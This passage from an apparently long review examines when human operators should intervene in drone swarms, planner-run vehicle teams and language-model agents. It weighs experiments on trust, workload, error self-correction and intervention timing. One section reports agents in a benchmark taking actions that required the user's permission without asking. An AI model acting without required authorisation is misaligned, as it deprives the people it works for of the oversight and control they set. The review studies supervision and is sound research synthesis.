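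Trust also affects whether people accept what a swarm proposes. In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020), Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass varied how reliable a swarm was and how much it revealed about its workings. Their 32 participants relied on the swarm more and responded faster when they trusted it more. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020), by the same researchers, tested whether reliability affects reliance through trust, because earlier experiments had disagreed. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023), Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues cite the second study as evidence that reliance depends on trust.

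Relying more on a swarm is useful if the swarm is usually right, but it can make operators complacent. Abioye and colleagues cite warnings that people over-trust highly reliable machines and become worse at detecting the machines' errors. If so, when a swarm improves, it makes fewer errors, but its operator catches a smaller share of those that remain.

### Noticing that a drone is wrong

Operators can't correct a mistake they don't notice. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested whether people noticed mistakes, separately from whether they intervened, by showing them recorded missions. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds and showed several drones on a search, with a map, live video and explanations of the drones' actions. In some recordings, a drone misread its surroundings. One, for example,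 mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it.

The 78 crowd workers each watched one recording and answered questions about it. They got 62.5% of the answers right when a single drone had correctly detected mist, but only 23% when a single drone had mistaken an object for a person. Seven people who flew or developed drones watched all the recordings, and five of them also believed that the object was a person. If only two in seven operators notice an error like this, they can correct at most 29% of such errors, even with better controls.

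Of the crowd workers who saw the drone track the wrong object, 81% looked at its video or mentioned wanting to. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute the errors to automation bias and think the drone's explanations made that bias worse. Poor visibility is another possible cause, because 10 of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video concerned this recording. The drones gave their interpretation of events in every recording, so the study can't show whether people would have judged better without it.

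Detailed explanations didn't help either. When two events happened at once and one drone was wrong, 64% of crowd workers understood both drones' actions with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Many complained that events happened too fast.

A direct prompt to take over worked much better. When a drone had a mechanical failure, a blinking icon prompted the operator to take manual control, and six of the seven experienced participants noticed it and said they would have done so. But software can show such a prompt only for problems it detects, so none appears when a drone mistakes an object for a person.

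### Asking for better images

Abioye and colleagues tested whether operators make better decisions when they can ask for more information. In an online simulation, 120 people supervised drones searching a park for casualties. The drones sent back low-resolution images, and operators decided whether each one showed a casualty. One group could also request a sharper image. This request was a redirection, because it sent a free drone to the spot, and it took extra time.

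| | Without requests | With requests |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct classifications | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Casualties wrongly dismissed | 83 | 49 |

The group that could request sharper images did so for 47% of the images it classified. It was right on 88% of those images and on 86% of the others. If people had made requests at random, their accuracy on the others should have stayed near the 73% achieved by the group that couldn't make requests. They probably requested sharper versions of the images they found difficult and classified the easier ones immediately, which is how an operator should use an intervention that takes time.

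Abioye and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two groups performed about equally well, partly because the study's score combined speed and accuracy and gave speed twice the weight. The number of casualties correctly identified also did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could request images dismissed fewer casualties by mistake but got through fewer images in the time available. They also reported a significantly higher workload and more trust in the swarm.

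Which group did better depends on how many rescue crews are available. If crews are scarce, accuracy matters more because a false alarm can delay help for someone else. If there are plenty of crews, it may be better to check more places and accept some wasted trips.

### When the swarm changes size

The number of robots can change during a mission, as some fail and others join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied how such changes affect the person watching. In two experiments, with 16 and 18 participants, people watched a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip. Participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

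Small changes in swarm size had a surprising effect on workload ratings but hardly changed accuracy. Compared with clips of the same size that followed no change, people tended to rate a clip as equally or more demanding if it had two fewer drones than the one before, and as equally or less demanding if it had two more. Hunt and colleagues think the effort of watching a larger swarm lingers for a while, and that gradual increases let people adapt.

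The pattern in workload disappeared when the number of drones changed by eight or more. Accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful.

Small changes had modest effects, and the participants only watched. Hunt and colleagues note that in practice software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and handle new problems. Still, the results suggest that fan-out isn't fixed, because how demanding a swarm is to watch depends partly on how many robots the operator was watching a moment ago. Taking a few robots away from an overloaded operator may not relieve them immediately.

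### What separates helpful from harmful steering

Comparing the experiments by Kolling and colleagues and by Nam and colleagues suggests that steering works best when the swarm needs one decision at a time. Nam's flock moved together, so one person could choose its direction. Kolling's robots had to watch the whole map at once, so a command that sent some of them to one place left another uncovered. The swarm's cohesion also matters. In a November 2026 herding experiment, *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, people got more of 25 simulated flocking agents into a pen when the agents stayed close together.

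Steering is also more useful when the swarm's program has a weakness that a person can see, such as getting stuck behind a wall. A better program can remove the weakness, so that advantage may not last. Kolling's spreading program beat the average operator on every map. Nam's operators beat one search algorithm, but a better algorithm might have beaten them.

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were novices, and training could change the results a lot. Kolling and colleagues also tested two experienced operators who had helped design the system. Using selection with 100 robots, they scored 72% on the open map, 64% with two rooms and 60% with corridors and rooms. On the same maps, the average novice scored 49%, 38% and 35%, and the spreading program scored 75%, 51% and 40%. The expert scores come from single missions, but they suggest that a skilled operator can beat a good program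 where walls divide the space. On the unknown map, the program still beat the experts, 61% to 50%.

Simulation can favour either the program or the operator. Kolling and colleagues point out that the designers of a simulated mission know exactly what it will involve, so they can write a program to fit it. A real mission may change without warning, and an operator who learns of the change could then be much more useful than these scores suggest. Abioye's simulation left out bad weather and drained batteries, which would give a real operator more reasons to intervene but could also leave them with worse images and fewer drones to send.

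## Experiments on vehicle teams run by a planner

Overrides are easy to count when a planner runs the team, because the planner produces a schedule that the operator can accept or change. With a swarm, researchers often have to guess what the group was about to do when the operator stepped in. Much of the evidence on planners comes from one simulator, OPS-USERS, which researchers at MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences developed with US Navy funding.

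### How OPS-USERS works

The operator supervises four simulated vehicles: a helicopter-style drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The team searches an area for moving targets, tracks those it finds and destroys the hostile ones. The targets' locations are unknown at the start.

The vehicles divide tasks by auction. Each one calculates how much a task would add to the value of its schedule and bids that amount. For example, if a target needs a second look, the fixed-wing drone might bid 8 points because it will pass nearby anyway, while the helicopter drone might bid only 3 because it would have to turn back. The fixed-wing drone would then win the task. The vehicles repeat the bidding until no two claim the same task, which takes less than a second with four vehicles and ten tasks.

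A vehicle with time to spare searches for new targets along the route most likely to reveal one. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so the vehicles plan only four waypoints ahead. A vehicle can therefore keep searching nearby while a large area on the other side of the map goes unsearched.

The operator decides which tasks the team should do but can't steer individual vehicles. When the planner finds a better schedule, a button turns green and a sound plays. The operator can compare the new schedule with the current one and accept it, or edit it by dragging in tasks that the planner left out. If no vehicle has room for a task, it comes back out of the schedule. Editing a proposed schedule is an override. The operator can also click on the map to create a search task. This is a redirection, because it gives the vehicles a new goal to bid for.

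Only the operator can identify a target as hostile, friendly or unknown, or approve a weapon launch. A simulated command centre also sends the operator text messages with orders, intelligence and questions.

Cummings and colleagues describe this operator as on the loop. In this report's terms, the operator is in the loop for the task list, because a new list takes effect only after the operator approves it. If the operator ignores a new list, the vehicles keep following the last approved one and can still swap tasks among themselves.

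### Operators compared with an obedient one

In the 2011 experiment by Cummings and colleagues, participants ran three ten-minute missions. The planner offered a new schedule every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third. It could produce one about every ten seconds, but the researchers withheld the extra ones to control the pace.

If the nine participants in the analysis looked at schedules only when prompted and changed 30% of them at every pace, they changed about six schedules per mission when prompted every 30 seconds, four at 45 seconds and one or two at 120 seconds.

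One person played the obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This person accepted every new schedule and added search tasks only when told to.

| Measure | Nine operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Targets found | At least 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at 30 and 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
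| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Using one person for the baseline matters little, because someone who accepts everything has few decisions to make. After 27 missions, this person was probably also quicker than the others at identifying targets and answering messages, which would make the baseline harder to beat.

The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground when new schedules came less often. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because the vehicles search when they have no other tasks. A newly found target adds tracking work, but the vehicles can't start on it until the operator approves a schedule that includes it, so long intervals leave them free to search. Replanning less often might therefore have provided some of the operators' advantage in area at the shorter intervals. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the test of whether the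 operators' advantage depended on the interval found no significant effect (p = 0.50).

The operators still found more targets at 120 seconds, when the two sides covered about the same area, so they must have been searching better places or returning to places at better times. A target can wander into an area that a vehicle has already searched, so covering new ground isn't always the best way to find it.

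### Why only the search improved

The search improved because operators could make up for a weakness in the planner. The planner's routes were only four waypoints long, while an operator could spot a distant gap on the map at a glance. The operator only had to create a search task there, and the vehicles rearranged their schedules to fill the gap.

Operators had no similar opportunity to improve tracking. To decide when to revisit a target, the planner estimates how quickly the target's position is becoming uncertain and weighs this against the positions and fuel of all the vehicles. People can't do these calculations every few seconds. The planner was also already tracking targets between 79% and 99% of the time, so even a perfect operator could have added little.

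Once the operator had marked a target as hostile, the armed drone followed it and waited for permission to fire. The result shows that editing schedules and adding search tasks didn't lead to more hostile targets being destroyed. It doesn't show that the mission could do without human approval, because the obedient operator also had to give permission to fire.

Operators who found many more targets still destroyed no more hostile ones, which limits the importance of the 50% figure. Cummings and colleagues write that the ultimate goal was to destroy as many targets as possible, and they treat the number found as a measure of search quality. Perhaps one armed drone couldn't do more in ten minutes, or the operators found the extra targets too late. The same improvement would matter much more in a rescue, where finding people is most of the job.

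The comparison excludes target identification because no version of the system automated it. Cummings and colleagues expected humans to keep doing this job for the near future because automatic target recognition was poor in 2011. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so this part of the division of labour may be the most outdated.

### Nine operators out of 31

The gains come from a favourable selection of participants made after the experiment. All 31 were told to check the planner's schedules at set intervals, but a statistical analysis of their behaviour showed that only nine did.

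The nine played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to view unmanned vehicles negatively. This result is awkward for a system meant for military use, because the participants most like its future users were not among the nine.

To see how much the selection could matter, suppose the nine found 50% more targets than the obedient operator and the other 22 only matched the obedient operator. The average gain for all 31 would be about 15%. If the 22 had found 20% fewer targets, the average gain would be almost zero. The comparison doesn't include the 22, so these figures for them are invented, but they show that the published gain is compatible with a typical operator adding nothing.

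The nine operators' 50% gain may not come only from the schedules they changed. They could also add search tasks of their own, which the obedient operator never did, so the experiment measures the combined effect of overrides and added tasks. The paper reports the gain next to the 30% of schedules that operators changed, which makes it easy to credit the changes alone.

The redirections may well have mattered more than the schedule changes, because they were the direct way to send vehicles to distant, unsearched ground. The two also overlap, since an operator who created a search task might drag it into the next schedule if it was missing, and the log would count that as a changed schedule. To separate them, the researchers would need a third kind of operator who added search tasks freely but accepted every schedule.

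The nine operators were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier studies had found that performance can drop. The 44% excludes time spent watching, but it includes identifying targets and answering messages, which any operator has to do, so it does not measure how much time they spent intervening.

### Operators who wouldn't work with the planner

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) included the remaining participants in an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. They found that operators who ignored the planner's prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and made the team perform worse.

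The nine cooperative operators looked at schedules when the planner offered them, but still changed almost a third. The other operators essentially ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. They differed from the nine in when they replanned, but weren't necessarily harder to please about what a schedule contained.

Rapid replanning could do harm. Each time operators check the schedules, they look away from the map, where targets may need identifying. Rapid replanning can also leave the vehicles less time to search, as the obedient operator's results suggest. Similarly, in swarms, a command can do more good if the operator waits before giving it, an effect called neglect benevolence.

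Clare's (2013) MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, describes a possible vicious circle in which an overloaded operator loses situation awareness and makes poorer decisions about when to intervene. The team then performs worse, the operator trusts the planner less and intervenes too often, and the workload rises further.

Still, the 2010 result is a correlation. The experiment did not assign participants to follow or ignore the prompts, so those who replanned rapidly may have been worse at the task for other reasons. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft, and people with video-game experience tended to cooperate more and perform better.

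Gamers could also trust the planner too much. In a thesis experiment, Clare tried to shape people's trust in the planner before the mission began. Gamers primed to trust it less achieved 10% better team performance than gamers primed to trust it more. Because Clare deliberately changed people's expectations, this result is better evidence than the 2010 correlation that trust itself affects performance. An operator who opens every schedule on time but approves it without much thought loses the advantage that the nine had over the obedient operator.

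### Letting operators set the pace

In the earlier experiment, frequent prompts raised workload and lowered performance, and about 35% of participants reported frustration with the planner. Operators generally couldn't wait the full 120 seconds between schedules. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, therefore gave operators a dial to set the pace.

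All 29 participants had already used OPS-USERS, either in an earlier experiment or in practice just beforehand. Each ran three 15-minute missions in which the dial started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could set it anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

| | Started at 30 s | Started at 45 s | Started at 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never moved the dial | 12 | 13 | 8 |
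| Average setting over the mission | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Median setting over the mission | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |

The starting value strongly influenced the setting people chose, as defaults often do. But it had no significant effect on how often, on average, people opened the schedules, which they could do at any time. Apparently people kept to their own preferred pace whatever the dial was set to.

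Performance still depended on the dial's starting value. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. Clare and colleagues take this as support for the earlier finding that frequent prompts hurt performance.

That explanation is incomplete, because people opened the schedules about equally often from all three starting points, and the average dial setting wasn't correlated with any measure of performance. If frequent prompts hurt performance, they must have done so some other way, such as by distracting people who chose not to respond. The scenarios could also be the cause. Each mission used a different one, and Clare and colleagues say only that they were similar in difficulty. If each starting value was always paired with the same scenario, a slightly harder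 scenario could have produced the same pattern.

The dial seems to have evened out the workload. Shorter fixed intervals had made operators busier, but with the dial, the time they spent busy didn't differ significantly between starting values. The dial didn't improve overall performance. Every participant had one, so judging its benefits requires comparing this experiment with the previous one, which had shorter missions.

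There may be no single best rate of replanning for a whole mission. In a companion paper on adjustable prompts, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that with more replanning the team destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. The increase in destroyed targets makes sense, because an attack on a newly found target has to wait for a schedule that includes it. Tracking may have suffered because new schedules pulled vehicles away from targets they were about to revisit. Frequent replanning may therefore help one part of the mission and harm another, and whether this is an improvement depends on which part matters more.

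### Letting operators change the planner's goals

An operator could correct the goal that the planner uses to compare schedules, instead of correcting each schedule. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 30 people in three groups of ten.

One group had the usual planner with fixed goals. The other two could choose among five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these groups had checkboxes and could select any combination, while the other had radio buttons and could select only one goal at a time. Selected goals had a weight of 1 in the planner's calculations. Unselected goals had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero.

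Each person ran two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same in one and changed every five minutes in the other, from searching widely without destroying anything to destroying every hostile target.

The groups didn't differ significantly in the area they searched or in the targets they found, tracked or destroyed over a whole mission. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

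The paper's abstract lists "fewer interventions" among the benefits of adjusting several goals, but that comparison is between the two adjustable versions. People with checkboxes changed the goals 12.4 times per mission and people with radio buttons 28.3 times, while the group with fixed goals couldn't change them. So the result shows that operators need fewer commands when one command can express what they want, not that adjustable goals reduce interventions compared with fixed ones.

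The one clear advantage of radio buttons appeared in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when searching was the top priority. People with radio buttons found more targets in that period than either of the other groups. Radio buttons give the planner a single goal, which suits an order that has only one.

The operators with radio buttons also made the most serious mistakes. Three of them destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other two groups did. Every launch in all three groups needed the operator's approval, but this step didn't stop the forbidden attacks. Clare and colleagues suggest that constantly switching between goals made mistakes more likely, though they can't rule out poor training or design. Three people are also too few to be sure that the buttons caused the mistakes.

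People who had checkboxes answered more of the command centre's questions correctly than either of the other groups, which suggests better situation awareness. At two points in the mission with changing orders, they also replied faster than people with fixed goals, a sign that they had attention to spare. They rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their mission scores were no better, and that extra confidence could be a risk in a real mission.

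Adjustable goals didn't make the planner easy to understand. One participant who used checkboxes wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Others complained that the planner left tasks undone while vehicles seemed idle. Such complaints can be mistaken, because a vehicle may be short of fuel or about to leave for a later task. But an operator who can't see this has reason to override a good schedule.

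A schedule that scores worse may not be a mistake. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions in advance. Their instructions emphasised valuable targets and short missions. By those two measures, the best plans came from the version in which people couldn't change the planner's goals. But interviews showed that people had also considered other factors, such as the risk to the drones. Whether their changes were harmful overrides depends on whether the instructions or their own priorities better matched what the mission needed.

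### Editing drone assignments

Outside OPS-USERS, *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) tested a planner for disaster response. Twenty pairs of people controlled six simulated drones, with one person planning and the other watching the cameras. They had ten minutes to find 20 targets, with only vague hints about their locations.

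The planner in this system decides which drone goes to which task. The drones exchange messages with a base station about how well each possible assignment would work, given what the other drones might do. If the operator assigns a drone by hand, the system removes that drone's other options and recalculates the other drones' assignments.

Each pair did the task with and without the planner. They also did it with all six drones working throughout and with three failing one by one at unexpected moments.

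| | Without planner | With planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments by hand, no failures | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Assignments by hand, three failures | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Workload of the person planning, no failures | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Workload of the person planning, three failures | 31.0 | 29.9 |

With the planner, the operator made about 5 assignments instead of about 25, which is a large saving in work but not a fall in the intervention rate. Without the planner, the operator made the assignments by hand and had no automatic choices to override, so only the five or so edits made with the planner were interventions.

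The planner made no significant difference to the number of targets found. This fits the OPS-USERS results. In both versions, the operators chose the areas to search, and the planner only matched drones to those areas. If finding targets depends mainly on looking in the right places, automating the assignments should save effort but not help find many more targets.

The experiment also does not show whether the five edits helped, because it had no comparison group that used the planner and accepted every assignment, like the obedient operator in OPS-USERS.

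When drones failed, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the planner and 2.6 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and results varied so widely with the planner that a few pairs may account for much of the gap. The effect of the failures is also uncertain, because the mission with failures always came straight after the matching mission without them, and performance declined over the session, probably because people got tired.

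When nothing went wrong, the person responsible for planning rated the work as more demanding with the automated planner than without it, despite making far fewer assignments. When failures occurred, the work was rated slightly less demanding with the planner. Checking the planner's assignments takes effort, and one participant described watching the next assignment "from the corner of my eye". The planner seems to help mainly when a failure would otherwise force the operator to redo the plan in a hurry.

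When an operator moved a drone, the planner rearranged the others to fit, and the operator sometimes disliked the new arrangement and changed it too. A count of edits may therefore overstate how often the planner's original choice was wrong.

In interviews, participants said they could leave the easy assignments to the planner and concentrate on the hard ones. They wanted a way to tell it which areas mattered most and what to do if a drone failed. Without one, some sent two drones to an important area in case one failed.

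## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent works one step at a time, so its operator has to decide whether to intervene based on a half-finished job, whereas a planner shows its operator the whole schedule before the vehicles follow it. Researchers have studied intervention in language-model agents using real people, AI models simulating people, and programs that intervene automatically. Most of the experiments involve only one agent.

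### Taking over from a web agent

Guo and colleagues had 20 people, aged 20 to 30, each supervise a single agent, CowPilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to operate a web browser. CowPilot highlighted each action before carrying it out, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. Everyone did ten set tasks, such as checking the trade-in value of a video game, and ten of their own choice.

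| Average per task | Set tasks | Users' own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Human steps | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent time | 93 s | 72 s |
| Human time | 24 s | 14 s |

By these averages, people did 18% of the steps on the set tasks and 13% on tasks of their own. Both figures are far below the 35% implied by the dataset's totals, so the true share is uncertain. Users could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the records may leave out some of the worst runs.

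People took over mainly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, when it went against a preference, or when it couldn't handle part of a page, such as a drop-down menu or a captcha. Users often hadn't stated the preference in advance. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might think of the brand only after seeing the agent pick another one. Such an override corrects the outcome, but the agent may still have made a reasonable choice given the information it had.

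A clustering algorithm sorted the users into four styles:

- **Hands-off** users never took over in the recorded tasks.
- **Takeover** users did so rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often and passed control back and forth.
- **Collaborative** users stepped in earlier and briefly, and consistently handed the task back.

Guo and colleagues set the algorithm to find four groups, so it would have found four among any 20 people with varied habits. The styles are useful descriptions, but they may not be sharply distinct.

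Supervising the agent didn't clearly save time. When users were asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, their average answer was 4.05 out of 7, which is neutral. They had to keep watching the agent in case it needed correcting.

### Predicting when a user will step in

Guo and colleagues trained AI models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user was about to take over. They excluded hands-off users. With accurate predictions, an agent could pause when the user was about to take over and otherwise leave the user alone.

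In the test data, 37 of 251 steps called for an intervention. The best model, based on Google's Gemma, flagged about 16 steps, eight of them correctly, and missed the other 29 interventions. Its overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same score as always predicting no intervention. The paper reports an improvement of 61 to 63 points, but this is over untrained versions of the same models, and the untrained Gemma model predicted an intervention at almost nine out of ten steps.

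Guo and colleagues then built the predictions into CowPilot, so that it prompted users for input only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people used the new version and rated it 36.8% higher, on average, than the original 20 users rated the old one. On the question about saving time, the new version averaged 5.25, compared with 4.05 for the old one.

Users may have liked being interrupted less, whether or not the agent picked the right moments. To test this, the researchers would need a version that asked just as rarely but at random moments. The comparison is also imprecise because 12 of the 16 users had never used the old version. It covers only ratings, so the tasks may not have turned out any better.

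### Errors that agents correct themselves

An operator who steps in at the first sign of trouble may be fixing an error the agent would have fixed itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often this could happen, using recorded runs of single agents working without intervention. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs on desktop programs and websites. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents later corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%).

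| Agent's model and type of task | Errors | Corrected by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, web | 201 | 32.8% |

The median recovery took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78.

These figures suggest that an operator who waited two steps before stepping in would have fewer errors to handle, and that most of them would need help. On the desktop tasks, the agents would have corrected 55% of the errors anyway, so an operator who stepped in at every error would have done so unnecessarily more than half the time. At least half of the self-correcting errors would be fixed within two steps. Of the errors that remained, at most about 38% would still correct themselves.

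Stepping in too soon takes up the operator's attention and may derail a recovery already under way. It could also make the agent worse at handling later errors. After correcting one error, the agents corrected 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 48% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues think the agents reuse what worked the first time. Another possible reason is that the types of error an agent has already corrected are likely to be easy ones. Duan and colleagues couldn't measure how much harm an early intervention would have done, because nobody intervened in these runs.

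Waiting to intervene also has risks, as it does in swarms with neglect benevolence when the group is heading for a hazard. Agents can reverse some mistakes, such as closing a page, but not others, such as sending an email. Correcting only some errors also didn't seem to help much. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected all their errors, but only 18% when they corrected some and 21% when they corrected none.

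### Predicting which errors need help

Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, to tell the two kinds of error apart as soon as an error occurs. It receives the goal of the task and up to five recent steps, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. It then combines two sources of evidence:

- Several statistical models, trained on past errors, each give a score $p_j$ between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the agent is less likely to recover.
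- A language model reads the same steps and gives a verdict $a$, which is 1 if it expects the agent to stay stuck and 0 if it expects a recovery.

In simplified form, the estimated chance that the agent stays stuck is

$$q=\sigma\Big(b+g\,a+\sum_j\big[w_j+(2a-1)\,v_j\big]\,p_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights $g$, $w_j$ and $v_j$ come from training, as does $b$, which differs between agents. The factor $2a-1$ is either 1 or −1, so each score has a weight of $w_j+v_j$ if the language model expects trouble and $w_j-v_j$ if it expects a recovery. This lets ReCoF rely on a statistical model more in the situations where it has proved reliable. If $q$ reaches a set threshold, ReCoF predicts that the error will need help.

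On 238 new desktop errors, ReCoF was right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent. The agents never corrected about 70% of the errors ReCoF flagged, so roughly 30% of interventions based on its flags would have been unnecessary. It missed 25% to 41% of the uncorrected errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was barely more accurate than the language model's verdict alone (76.5% versus 76.2%).

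A real operator would have a harder job, because Duan and colleagues gave ReCoF the location of each error. ReCoF also predicts only what the agent will do without help. The operator may be unable to correct some of the errors that the agent can't, and might need only five seconds for some that the agent would correct in 20 steps. The best error to work on is the one where help makes the most difference, as in Swamy and colleagues' model of how operators choose between robots.

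### Letting the agent fail before it asks

A simpler way to decide when an agent needs help is to count its failures. Wang, He and Lu (2026) tested this in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, with real people helping a single agent in the video game Minecraft. The agent split each task into subtasks, and a subtask that ran out of time counted as a failure. The agent first tried to solve the problem itself and asked a person only after too many failures in a row.

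Ten experienced players acted as experts on 15 tasks. Their advice worked like a redirection, except that the agent chose when to ask for it. For example, an agent might wander over the surface looking for stone until an expert told it to dig.

| | Success, easy tasks | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 100% | 64% | 10% | – |
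| Expert reads the agent's log | 100% | 86% | 68% | 310 s |
| Expert answers questions | 100% | 96% | 82% | 79 s |

In the last version, a language model asked the expert specific questions and turned the answers into a new plan. This raised success on hard tasks by 14 points and cut the expert's time by about three-quarters. Experts seem to spend much of their effort finding out what went wrong, and good questions can spare them most of that work.

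The agent lacked some basic knowledge, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe. Experts would probably help an agent less if it already knew the game well.

Wang and colleagues then varied how many times the agent could fail before asking for help. On a hard task, making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut human participation from nearly 30% of the total time to 10%, but success fell sharply when the limit was higher than three. On a medium task, making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a limit of five.

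The hard task needs more steps, so the agent has more ways to get into a situation it can't escape. This makes it difficult to set one limit for every task. A limit of three worked for both tasks here, but it made the agent ask for help earlier than necessary on the sword task.

Human participation is the share of the total time that experts spent helping. This share can fall just because the agent spends longer failing, which increases the total. But the time experts spent helping also fell as the limit rose, levelling off at 50 to 60 seconds on the hard task. The agent could not solve some problems without an expert, however long it kept trying.

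### More and less participation

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the human user took part. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the user in 397 tasks. The researchers adapted the customer-service tasks from a benchmark for single agents, and the coding, research and bargaining tasks from one for teams of agents.

At the lowest level tested, the agents worked alone. At the middle level, they could ask the user for information, feedback or permission. At the highest level, the user also sent an unprompted message with relevant information at a fixed point in the task.

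Letting agents ask a simulated user for help raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. The gain was 16.9 points with GPT-4.1 and essentially zero with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. In Llama's coding tasks, the simulated user took 41% of the steps, but the success rate stayed at 1.7%. GPT-4.1 did worse on airline tasks when it could ask for help, completing three of 31 compared with five when it worked alone.

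Little of this measures intervention itself, because the user was mostly answering questions and granting permission. Wu and colleagues also designed the benchmark to exclude tasks that an agent could complete just as well without a human, so the gains show how well agents use the help they need but not how often they need it.

The unprompted message is closer to an intervention. Wu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 on the coding and research tasks.

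| | Coding (115 tasks) | Research (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, agents alone | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Success, agents can ask | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Success, user also sends a message | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| Failures that became successes with the message | 19 | 8 |
| Successes that became failures with the message | 6 | 7 |
| Human share of steps, without and with the message | 22% and 27% | 7% and 14% |

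By the break-even rule above, the message had a much wider margin on coding tasks than on research tasks. On coding, it rescued 19 of 55 failures (35%) and spoiled 6 of 60 successes (10%). At those rates, it helps if the agents fail more than about 22% of the time, and they failed 48% of the time. On research, it rescued 8 of 10 failures but spoiled 7 of 20 successes, which puts the break-even point at about 30%, barely below the actual failure rate of 33%.

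Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each task ran only once at each level. Wu and colleagues attribute the spoiled tasks to messages that came too early or that repeated or distracted from what the agents were doing. They sent the message at a fixed point, so an operator who chose when to send it might have done better. The amount of added human work is also uncertain, because the human share of steps without the message is 32% for coding and 20% for research in another table of the paper.

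### Permission and safety

Thirty-five of the tasks included an action that required the user's permission. Letting the agents consult the user raised the share of these tasks without an unauthorised action by an average of 26.9 percentage points. With GPT-4.1, the share was 100% when the agents could ask only for permission, 51% when they could ask only for information, and 54% when they could ask only for feedback.

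This result shows that agents usually request permission when they have a way to. It is weaker evidence on whether the permission improves outcomes, because the measure counts any authorised action as safe. A user who approved a harmful action without reading the request would get the same score as one who checked every detail.

### What simulated users leave out

Researchers can use a simulated user to give several agents the same help and compare how well the agents use it. But a simulated user is a poor substitute for a human operator in studies of how supervision tires people or fails.

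Wu and colleagues can tell their simulated users to be impatient, but these users are language models, which review the hundredth request as carefully as the first. They therefore can't develop the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

The benchmark does not measure the delay caused by asking a person for help. It counts steps, and the agent pauses while the simulated user replies, so a one-word answer counts the same as a careful review. In the Minecraft experiment, a real expert needed an average of 79 seconds on each hard task, even when the questions were well chosen. If one operator supervised ten agents, their requests would also have to wait in a queue.

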